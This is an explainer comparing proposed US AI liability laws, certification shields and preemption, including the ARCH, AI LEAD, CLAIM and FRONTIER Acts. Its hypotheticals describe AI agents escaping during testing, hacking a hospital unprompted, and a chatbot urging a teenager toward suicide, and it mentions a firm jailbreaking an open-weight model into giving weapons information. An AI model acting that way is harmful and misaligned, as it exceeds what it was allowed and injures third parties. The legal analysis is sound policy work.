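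Unlike products liability, the Act does not depend on a sale, so it would cover a model that escaped during testing and apparently one that a spy stole. Anyone who suffered catastrophic harm could sue, alone or in a class action, within six years of when they discovered or should have discovered the injury. The state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm involved critical infrastructure.

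### Declaring models to be products

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would make a frontier model a product even if its developer supplies it as a service, which would settle one of the main questions in the San Francisco lawsuits. People could then sue under their state's existing products liability law. The Act requires no minimum amount of harm, so the stroke patient could use it.

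Victims would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider the developer's testing, its security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. If the hospital agent finished its break-in within seconds, a shutdown button that took ten minutes to reach would not by itself protect the developer from liability. Matching the state of the art would not protect the developer either if it fell short of the practices listed in the bill. This partly answers Weil's complaint that negligence law excuses developers for harm that nobody knew how to prevent.

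The developer would have to keep logs and test results for six years. If it couldn't produce them, a court could assume that the missing records about safeguards or tests would have counted against it. This would help a hospital whose attacker's logs disappeared after 30 days, but only once the hospital had identified the developer, because the assumption covers whether the model was defective, not which model carried out the attack.

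Distributors and deployers could also be liable for a defective model, to the extent that they contributed to the harm, so the debt-collection firm that the ARCH Act would exempt might have to pay under this bill. The bill doesn't clearly remove the usual requirement that somebody has sold or distributed the product, so it might still not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory.

### The AI LEAD Act

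The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*) would create a federal right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Leake & Andersson note that it is partly based on a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts bills for state legislators. The bill has no computing threshold, so the maker of a small hiring tool would face the same rules as OpenAI.

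A victim could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. The developer would also be liable for a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous when it was sold or distributed, even if the developer had "exercised all possible care".

To prove careless design under the bill, a victim would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That is a serious obstacle if nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. The bill waives this requirement only for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". It is unclear whether the requirement also applies to strict liability claims.

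The bill goes further than ordinary negligence law by counting financial losses as harm. The stranger defrauded by an online-business agent in the earlier example could therefore sue without the new duty that Ramakrishnan proposes. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue includes only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Courts usually take "individual" to mean a human being. The stroke patient could sue, but the hospital might have to rely on state law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict.

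Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the system, or if they deliberately misused it and caused the harm. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, they could also have to pay what it would have owed. This is an odd answer to the judgment-proof problem, because in the hospital case the cost would fall on a small debt-collection firm that has far less money than a leading developer and could not have built a safer agent.

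Foreign developers could not deploy AI in the United States unless they named someone there to receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the harm occurred earlier.

### Harm done by agents

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026 (Targeted News Service). The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is the federal proposal closest to Weil's. It appears to be meant for victims like the hospital, which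 had no contract with the developer and would struggle to prove carelessness.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would instead amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent hacks unprompted. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would create civil and criminal liability for the companies and people behind the agent.

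Reports differ on how careless a developer would have to be to be held liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for reckless design. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, but under the "should have known" test a developer could be liable for ordinary carelessness. The final wording would matter a great deal to executives, who Murphy has said could go to prison.

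The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including over attempted hacking. Private victims might also benefit, because existing law already lets people sue hackers over certain losses. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to give victims an explicit right to sue developers and deployers, with strict liability for deaths and serious injuries. On 2 October, LaCasse described the senators' bill as a plan, though Graham (2026) had written a day earlier in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

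This bill would fit the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI developed and ran the agents, and a prosecutor would not need to show that the company had sold anything. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the family of a teenager whom a chatbot urged to kill himself.

### A federal duty of care, and state bills

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of nearly 300 pages of her Trump America AI Act on 18 March 2026 (Stone, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). Developers and deployers would owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Depending on how courts read it, this duty could help victims whose losses are purely financial. The draft would displace some state AI rules but let states adopt stronger protections, and Stone notes that general state consumer-protection law might largely survive.

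Bills in Illinois, New York and other states would apply products liability to AI that is unreasonably dangerous, lacks adequate warnings or causes harm through its design, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* Bills in some states would make developers and deployers jointly liable.

The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design goes further. Under it, a developer could be liable even if it was not careless, though not for conduct that a user or modifier intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

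### A stranger's version of a model disables a power grid

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model. Two years later, a stranger removes the model's safeguards, trains it further on attacks against industrial equipment, and uses it to black out a region for two days. The blackout causes $4 billion in losses, and the stranger has no money to pay for them.

| Proposal | Would the original developer be liable? | What the answer depends on |
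|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Yes, in all likelihood | Whether such an attack was reasonably foreseeable |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Probably | Whether the released model was defective |
| AI LEAD Act | Possibly | Whether it was careless or the released model was defective, and how a court reads "substantial modification" |
| CLAIM Act | Unclear | Whether the altered model still counts as the developer's agent |
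| AI Agent Accountability Act | Possibly | Whether safeguards that a stranger could remove were reasonable |
| Trump America AI Act | Possibly | Whether the developer did enough to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Rhode Island bill | No | The stranger intended the attack |

Under a special rule in the ARCH Act, the developer of an open-weight model would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or any model derived from it, within five years of release. The developer could hardly call an attack that used its model unforeseeable, because people have long known that users can strip safeguards from open models. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

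If the blackout came in the sixth year, the answer would be less clear. The special rule would no longer apply, but the Act's general rule has no time limit. Victims would argue that the general rule still covered them, and the developer would reply that this reading would make the five-year limit pointless.

Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a developer can avoid liability by proving that someone substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defence would probably fail, because a change doesn't count as substantial if the developer should have known that the release would make it possible. The victims would still have to prove a defect, but they could point out that the bill requires courts to consider how well the safeguards resist removal and whether the developer tested this before release.

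The AI LEAD Act is harder to apply. It protects a developer from strict liability if the sole cause of the harm was a substantial modification "not authorized or reasonably anticipated" by the developer. If the developer must have neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change, the defence fails for the same reason as before. But a developer might argue that it only needs to show it did not authorise the change, in which case a licence term forbidding cyberattacks would help. Even then, victims could argue that the model's original hacking ability was also a cause, and they could still sue for negligence.

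A developer sued under one of the bills about agents could argue that it released only a model and that someone else turned it into an agent. That argument would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model for agent work.

Even under the ARCH Act, victims might recover much less than $4 billion. Most people in a blackout lose money rather than suffer injury, as a shop owner does when the shop has to close for two days. The Act specifies which events are catastrophic but not which losses each victim can recover. If courts kept the usual limits on purely financial claims, the developer might pay for spoiled food and damaged machines but not for lost sales.

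Joint and several liability would help if the company that released the weights could not pay all the damages. Suppose it had only $1 billion and had built its model on another frontier developer's. If the victims could recover their full $4 billion in losses, the other developer would have to cover the remaining $3 billion, even if a court found it only a quarter responsible. Companies would then have a strong reason to find out who was building on their models and how carefully. Joint and several liability resembles Friedman's plan to make rivals pay, but it applies only to companies that contributed to the model.

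### Near misses and insurance

The Future of Life Institute's two bills and the AI LEAD Act do not include the punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes, and they do not require developers to carry insurance or set aside capital. Stanciuc's account of the CLAIM draft, 葉's account of the hacking bill and Barnes & Thornburg's highlights of Blackburn's draft mention neither such damages nor such a requirement.

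The ARCH Act is almost the opposite of Weil's proposal, because it imposes strict liability only after a catastrophe has happened. The developer in his clinical-trial example, whose system did $10 million of harm, would owe nothing under the Act. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not trigger strict liability either.

The hacking bill covers attempts, so it could punish some near misses. Executives could also face prison, even if the company went bankrupt, and insurance could not protect them from it. But unlike Weil's damages, the punishment would depend on what they did wrong, not on the size of the catastrophe they had risked.

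The ARCH Act would not require developers to carry insurance, so the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, with $5 billion in assets, would still choose the basic safety regime. The Act's findings describe harms too large for any victim or deployer to insure against, but the Act does nothing to ensure that the developer can pay for them.

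## Combining liability with regulation, certification and liability shields

Even a developer that could pay for a disaster has to guess how much care a court will expect of it. Legislators could settle how much care is required by setting safety standards, but they would then have to decide how far to protect a developer that meets them from lawsuits. Some proposals would block certain lawsuits against compliant developers, while others would require compliance and still let victims sue.

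### Certification in return for protection

Ball's 2025 framework offers protection in return for certification. It would work in five steps:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier. The certifier publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
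3. If the developer passes, victims cannot sue it in tort for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission audits the certifiers too, and can revoke the licence of one that behaves negligently.

The protection covers only tort claims, so states could still sue a certified developer under consumer-protection statutes. The developer would also remain liable when its own use of a model caused harm, for example if an agent escaped from a test and hacked a third party.

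Ball singles out misuse because he thinks tort law handles it badly for technologies with countless uses. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not because a criminal used its electricity. Intelligence has even more uses, so Ball doubts that a developer could call any misuse unforeseeable. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese start-up sold an agent called Manus that ran partly on an Anthropic model. If a business had harmed someone by using Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part in the harm.

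The comparison with phone companies is limited because a phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls, while a developer that runs its own model can check each request and refuse some of them. Ball also acknowledges that the government regulates many of these protected industries heavily. They are a precedent for replacing liability with regulation, which would burden developers more than a shield alone.

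Ball's plan still depends on liability, because developers would join mainly because of the threat of lawsuits. If courts usually blamed the criminal and not the developer, protection from misuse claims would be worth little, and few developers would pay for an audit to get it. He hopes business customers would also value the certificate.

### When the certifier is lax

Because developers choose their own certifiers, a certifier could attract business by demanding very little. Ball would discourage this by making every client's protection from liability depend on the certifier keeping its licence. If Company A's model causes a major harm after poor oversight by the certifier, the commission can revoke that licence, and Company B, which used the same certifier, loses its protection too.

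Suppose a lax certifier saves each client $30 million a year in precautions. Each client has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a harm that would lead the certifier to lose its licence, and every client would then lose protection worth $400 million. A sole client expects to lose $8 million a year, far less than it saves. With four clients, the chance that at least one causes such a harm is nearly 8 per cent, and each expects to lose about $31 million a year. That is more than each saves, so the fourth developer would do better to go elsewhere.

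This works only if losing protection is expensive. If Company A could get a new certificate within weeks and keep its protection for everything it had already done, it would lose far less than $400 million. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because there are so few frontier developers that one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits. Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument.

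The certifier's employees may also have worked for the developers they audit, or own shares in them. Ball suggests making employees sell these shares, or limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

### Illinois's SB 3444

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. To qualify, the developer must have published safety reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

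Ball's proposal requires a certifier to approve the developer's precautions, but Illinois's SB 3444 requires only that the developer publish its reports. The bill's shield is also not limited to misuse, so it could apply when a model causes a catastrophe unprompted.

Under SB 3444's thresholds, a developer whose carelessness did $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the same carelessness did $1.1 billion. One of Ball's optional changes would do the reverse, keeping full protection for smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million, and weakening or removing it for larger ones. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act uses thresholds similar to SB 3444's, but to impose strict liability.

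SB 3444 would shield developers from ordinary negligence suits over harms that reach $1 billion. They would remain liable for smaller accidents, and for catastrophes where the victims could prove recklessness. The best argument for starting the shield at $1 billion is that liability does little to prevent harms no developer could pay for. But the leading developers could pay for much more than $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a negligence suit over $10 billion or $100 billion of harm could still make them more careful.

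SB 3444 appears to have stalled. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a document from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office on a federal draft, lists a different Illinois measure, SB 315, among the leading frontier safety laws, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### Would developers stop at the minimum?

One objection to any shield is that a developer that has met the standard has no further reason to reduce the risk. Supporters can reply that a clear standard does more for safety than a remote threat of being sued. Ball points out that without such a standard, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI will probably write the first rules, in whatever cases reach them.

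Which side is right depends partly on how much the developer has to lose. In Ramakrishnan's earlier example, a developer that could cause a $200 billion disaster chooses among basic, advanced and comprehensive safety. Suppose the disaster would result from misuse and an uncertified developer would be strictly liable for it. The table shows what two developers would choose, with the total expected cost to society in brackets.

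| What the certifier requires | Developer with $5 billion to lose | Developer with $1.5 trillion to lose |
|---|---|---|
| No shield available | Basic ($2.01 billion) | Comprehensive ($400 million) |
| Basic safety | Basic ($2.01 billion) | Basic ($2.01 billion) |
| Advanced safety | Advanced ($1.05 billion) | Advanced ($1.05 billion) |
| Comprehensive safety | Doesn't join, stays at basic ($2.01 billion) | Comprehensive ($400 million) |

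If the certifier requires advanced safety, the shield makes the poorer developer more careful. Advanced safety costs it $50 million and removes its liability, while the basic regime would cost it $60 million including expected damages. Society gains $960 million. But without a shield, the richer developer would have chosen comprehensive safety. The certificate lets it stop at advanced safety, which costs society $650 million.

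The supporters' reply is therefore weakest for the richest developers, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit. It is stronger under present law than in the table, because nobody knows how often courts would hold developers liable for misuse. A developer that expected to win such cases might do little to prevent misuse without a standard.

A weaker shield would keep some of the incentive to do more. Under another of Ball's options, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could win by proving otherwise. Ball accepts that some developers might not join on those terms. The table's last row shows the same difficulty with a demanding standard. The poorer developer avoids it by not joining, which a compulsory standard would prevent.

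### California's SB 1047

Compulsory rules can also leave liability in place, and van der Merwe and colleagues want tort law to fill the gaps in regulation. California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. These included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

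The state attorney general could have sued if a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. Victims would have gained no new right to sue, but they would have kept their existing tort claims.

Ball counts SB 1047 as a liability-first law because judges and juries would have decided what reasonable care meant. That fairly describes the bill's central standard, but the bill would also have required safety plans, audits and shutdown controls, which are ordinary ex ante regulation.

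Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Negligence law has no such threshold, so people hurt by a smaller model could have sued whether or not the bill passed. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, kept the requirement to publish safety plans but dropped the general duty to take reasonable care.

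### Does federal preemption reach tort claims?

In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would report at least twice a year on whether the developers' precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Violations could cost a developer $1 million a day. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

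The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Existing tort claims would survive, because the draft preserves state laws of general applicability and "any remedy existing under the common law", which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says includes product liability claims.

A new state liability statute would be less secure. The ARCH Act, for example, is neither common law nor generally applicable, because it targets frontier developers. The federal draft defines development as what a developer does before it makes a model available, and lets states regulate what happens afterwards. A state could therefore probably make developers strictly liable for harm from a released model, but perhaps not for harm from one that escaped during testing. People hurt by the escaped model could still sue for negligence.

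Some tort claims may be barred even if a statute has a clause preserving them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a car that had no driver's airbag, although the federal statute preserved common-law liability. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict against Honda would have made it liable for one of those choices. An AI developer might similarly argue that a jury cannot find its precautions inadequate if a licensed auditor had accepted them. To succeed, it would probably have to show that the government had meant to let developers choose their precautions.

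The House draft shields auditors. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an auditor only for a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small firm might refuse work in which one missed flaw could cost it billions, but an auditor that isn't liable for carelessness has less reason to be thorough. The developer remains liable under the draft, so it still has a reason to fix a danger that its auditor missed. Ball's plan instead protects the developer and relies on the certifier to keep it careful.

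### What negligence adds to a federal standard

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which is based on the draft's frontier safety rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require licensed assessments only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor would generally lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

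The bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not add their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, but generally applicable laws would remain in force. A statute like the ARCH Act, which makes developers pay damages and imposes none of those duties, would be more likely to survive than under the June draft.

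Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer in the $200 billion example uses the basic safety regime, and its model is worth $10 billion to society. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the model would meet the federal standard. But spending another $40 million on advanced safety would remove $1 billion of expected harm, and a jury could still find the developer negligent for not spending it.

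The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could renew the final order after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This power could stop a disaster too large for any developer to pay for, which the threat of damages might not prevent.

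The fines and suspensions would not compensate victims, so after a $10 million break-in, the hospital would still have to sue to recover its losses. But a developer large enough to need an assessor would have to publish a redacted version of each assessment and keep the full one for five years. The hospital's lawyers could ask for the full version once they had sued.

### The Senate's duty of care

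In September 2026 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that under the bill developers would owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in federal court.

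The term "duty of care" comes from negligence law, but the senators were considering whether the commerce secretary should be able to help enforce it by demanding proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach.

The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons. The wording would determine whether this also blocked tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" blocked tort claims over a medical device that regulators had approved. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" about boat safety did not block a suit over an unguarded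 propeller. If the Senate used wording like that in *Riegel*, families of people killed by an AI-designed weapon might lose their claims, while the hospital kept its own.

According to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

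### Which victims could still sue

The table compares three cases: an agent breaks into the hospital unprompted, a customer orders the same break-in, and a terrorist uses a model to destroy $2 billion of property. A "yes" means the proposal would leave victims free to bring a tort claim against the developer, not that they would win.

| Proposal | Unprompted break-in | Customer orders the break-in | Terrorist attack |
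|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework, certified developer | Yes | Only for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence | Only for recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| SB 3444, developer that published its reports | Yes | Yes | Only for intentional or reckless conduct |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senate proposal | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

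The shields matter most in the terrorist case, because the terrorist is unlikely to have $2 billion to compensate the victims. If the developer was careless but not reckless or grossly negligent, either shield would leave the victims to bear the loss. Neither proposal includes a compensation fund like the one Congress created when it shielded vaccine makers.

### Why Ramakrishnan now wants regulation urgently

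In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI. Two years later he concluded that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that the country urgently needs ex ante regulation. But he and his co-authors had also written in 2024 that they would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, so his position changed less than these statements suggest.

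One reason for the change is that the dangers are closer. His 2026 article describes models that arguably find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and notes that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to surpass humans in nearly every field within the decade.

His other reason, developers' incentive not to investigate or disclose risks, would apply even if progress slowed. He thinks courts and legislatures cannot adequately remove this incentive by changing liability rules, so he wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks.

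Ramakrishnan still wants negligence to be the foundation of AI tort law, and he stops short of proposals that rely mainly on ex ante rules, such as the plan for mandatory testing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November 2026. Regulation would make negligence claims easier to decide, because a jury could see what independent experts had found and how the developer had responded. Negligence would also cover dangers that the experts missed. A developer that passed an inspection but ignored a later warning could still have to pay the people it hurt.

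## Who supports AI liability, from left to right

Some of liability's most powerful supporters want lawsuits to replace regulation, whereas Ramakrishnan wants them to reinforce it. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, also wants AI companies to face lawsuits, but under a new federal law.

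People who disagree about regulation can still agree on liability, because a law that lets victims sue need not create an agency or list required tests. Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley used this as a selling point for their AI LEAD Act. Their one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* (Senate Judiciary Committee), says the bill does not prescribe steps companies must take. Conservatives who see such a bill as an alternative to an agency can support it alongside progressives who still want the agency.

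### Why each side wants lawsuits

Hawley's early reason for supporting liability was distrust of agencies. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he complained that industries usually capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and asked OpenAI's Sam Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman thought people already could, but said clearer laws would be good. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, another witness, objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) recalls the exchange and still thinks the country needs both liability and regulation.

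Some on the right also support liability because they respect the common law, which judges develop case by case. Ball has drafted a federal statute that would set uniform national rules for developers but leave state common law in place, which he presents as a way to respect federalism. The argument appeals beyond the right too. Paul Ohm, who wants Congress to add strict liability, praised the common law's flexibility to Hawley's subcommittee, Roll Call reports.

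Some conservatives also see AI companies as a threat to property. Senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed letting people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from Hawley's office, calls such training stealing. Blumenthal's statement was about privacy, and he argued that consumers should not have to rely on "government enforcement alone".

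Progressives more often talk about corporate power. Durbin said "greedy tech companies" had designed chatbots to protect their profits instead of their users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, the left-leaning commentator Josh Marshall describes a history of Big Tech companies leaving other people to bear their costs. This is Weil's externality argument, though Marshall would also apply it to social media.

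Both parties want to protect children. Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a chatbot. Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. Under the bill, developers need not warn users about obvious risks, but Leake & Andersson note that courts would presume a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

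Concern for children has also led some senators from both parties to support direct rules. In October 2025 Hawley and another Republican, Katie Britt, joined three Democrats, Blumenthal, Mark Warner and Chris Murphy, to introduce the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors and create new crimes for some companies whose chatbots produce sexual content for minors, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office.

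AI safety groups worry more about catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute argues that the most powerful companies can't be trusted to take reasonable care, and that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the companies' labs. LawAI recommends that Congress make companies jointly and severally liable for AI harms, and consider limiting powerful developers' use of contracts to pass the cost to others.

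### What the supporters and opponents stand to gain

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the AI LEAD Act. So did the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm that sues technology companies. They say they support it because victims deserve a hearing before a judge and jury. More lawsuits would also bring these lawyers more fees, especially because the bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. But many injured families could not afford to sue unless a lawyer expected to earn a fee from the case.

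Parents' groups such as ParentsSOS and Parents RISE! want redress for harmed children and safer products. Encode AI, an AI policy group, also endorsed the bill. It draws a comparison with Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Encode thinks Congress made a mistake by shielding social media companies and should not repeat it with AI.

The Future of Life Institute does not stand to earn legal fees, but it has campaigned for years to slow the most advanced AI development. It may therefore mind less than most supporters if strict liability keeps some useful models off the market.

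AI companies have taken different positions. Bria AI, which makes image-generating models, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, but said the Act would be most valuable for setting clear standards, not for punishing companies afterwards. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". It had also backed the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes, which would save OpenAI money if a catastrophe happened.

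Investors have an interest too. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 that they were free to slow down. He also told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption and an approval process that "supersedes product liability", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Marcus suspects that investors like Sacks want to protect their stakes in AI companies. Sacks can praise existing liability law with little financial risk if it rarely makes developers pay damages.

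Sacks may also simply think the danger is small. He described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His position is some evidence for Weil's claim that liability can appeal to sceptics, but he is defending existing law, which requires much less of developers than Weil's version would.

On CNBC, Bessent made an argument similar to Sacks's. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, reports him saying that AI labs warned of a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield". He said the government would not give them one and that they could slow down whenever they liked. This is a good objection to any law that trades safety rules for immunity. But a law can regulate developers without shielding them, as the FRONTIER Act would, so the objection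 is a poor one against regulation in general.

Business groups that want to limit lawsuits are the natural opponents of this coalition. In *Product Liability*, the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) objects to holding manufacturers liable for risks they neither knew about nor could have anticipated. This objection is not specific to AI, but it would rule out liability for much of the harm that Weil most wants developers to pay for. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), written by lawyers who defend manufacturers, complains that the AI LEAD Act's findings probably rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found a company liable.

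### What the AI LEAD Act took from a conservative model

The AI LEAD Act draws partly on the model *Product Liability Act* of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. Hawley can therefore present the bill as an extension of rules that conservatives already accept. But ALEC intended its model law partly to restrain courts that it thought had "gone astray", and that law is much more lenient toward manufacturers than the bill is.

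| Question | ALEC's model | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a product? | An object, substance, mixture or raw material | Almost any AI system |
| Must the victim of a bad design show that a better one was possible? | Yes | Usually, but not if the design was manifestly unreasonable |
| Can a victim recover for emotional harm alone? | No | Yes |
| What happens to other legal claims? | The model law replaces them for injuries caused by products | They survive unless they conflict with the bill |
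| Can someone else pay if the maker can't? | A victim may be able to sue the seller | The deployer may have to pay |

The last row may explain the bill's odd rule on insolvent developers. Under ALEC's model, a victim normally can't sue a shop over a defective product, but can if the manufacturer is unable to pay. That rule makes more sense for a shop that chose which toys to stock than for a small business that uses an AI agent.

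ALEC's definition of a product seems to exclude all software, since it covers only gases, liquids and solids. ALEC's model legislation also rejects liability based on market share and would bar people injured by a product from suing for public nuisance instead. A legislator who liked ALEC's version could therefore object to much of what Durbin and Hawley added.

### How far the agreement goes

The supporters disagree about whether existing law is enough, and about whether a careful developer should ever have to pay.

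| Supporter | Wants a new liability law? | Would a developer pay despite taking reasonable care? | What would happen to state AI laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and Bessent | No | Only where existing law already says so | Trump has ordered officials to challenge some of them |
| Durbin and Hawley | Yes | Yes, if the system was unreasonably dangerous | Stronger protections would survive |
| Representative Lori Trahan | Yes | Yes, when an agent harms a third party | Her bills with Jay Obernolte would displace some |
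| Senator Marsha Blackburn | Yes | In some cases | Her draft would displace some |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes, in each state | Yes, after a catastrophe | Its bills would add to them |

The position in the first row is the furthest from the others. Weil warned in October that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If he is right, the threat of liability that Bessent relies on may not exist when agents act unprompted. Mark Cuban, another investor, replied to Sacks that liability presumes Congress can pass new laws for AI or courts can work out how to apply the old ones.

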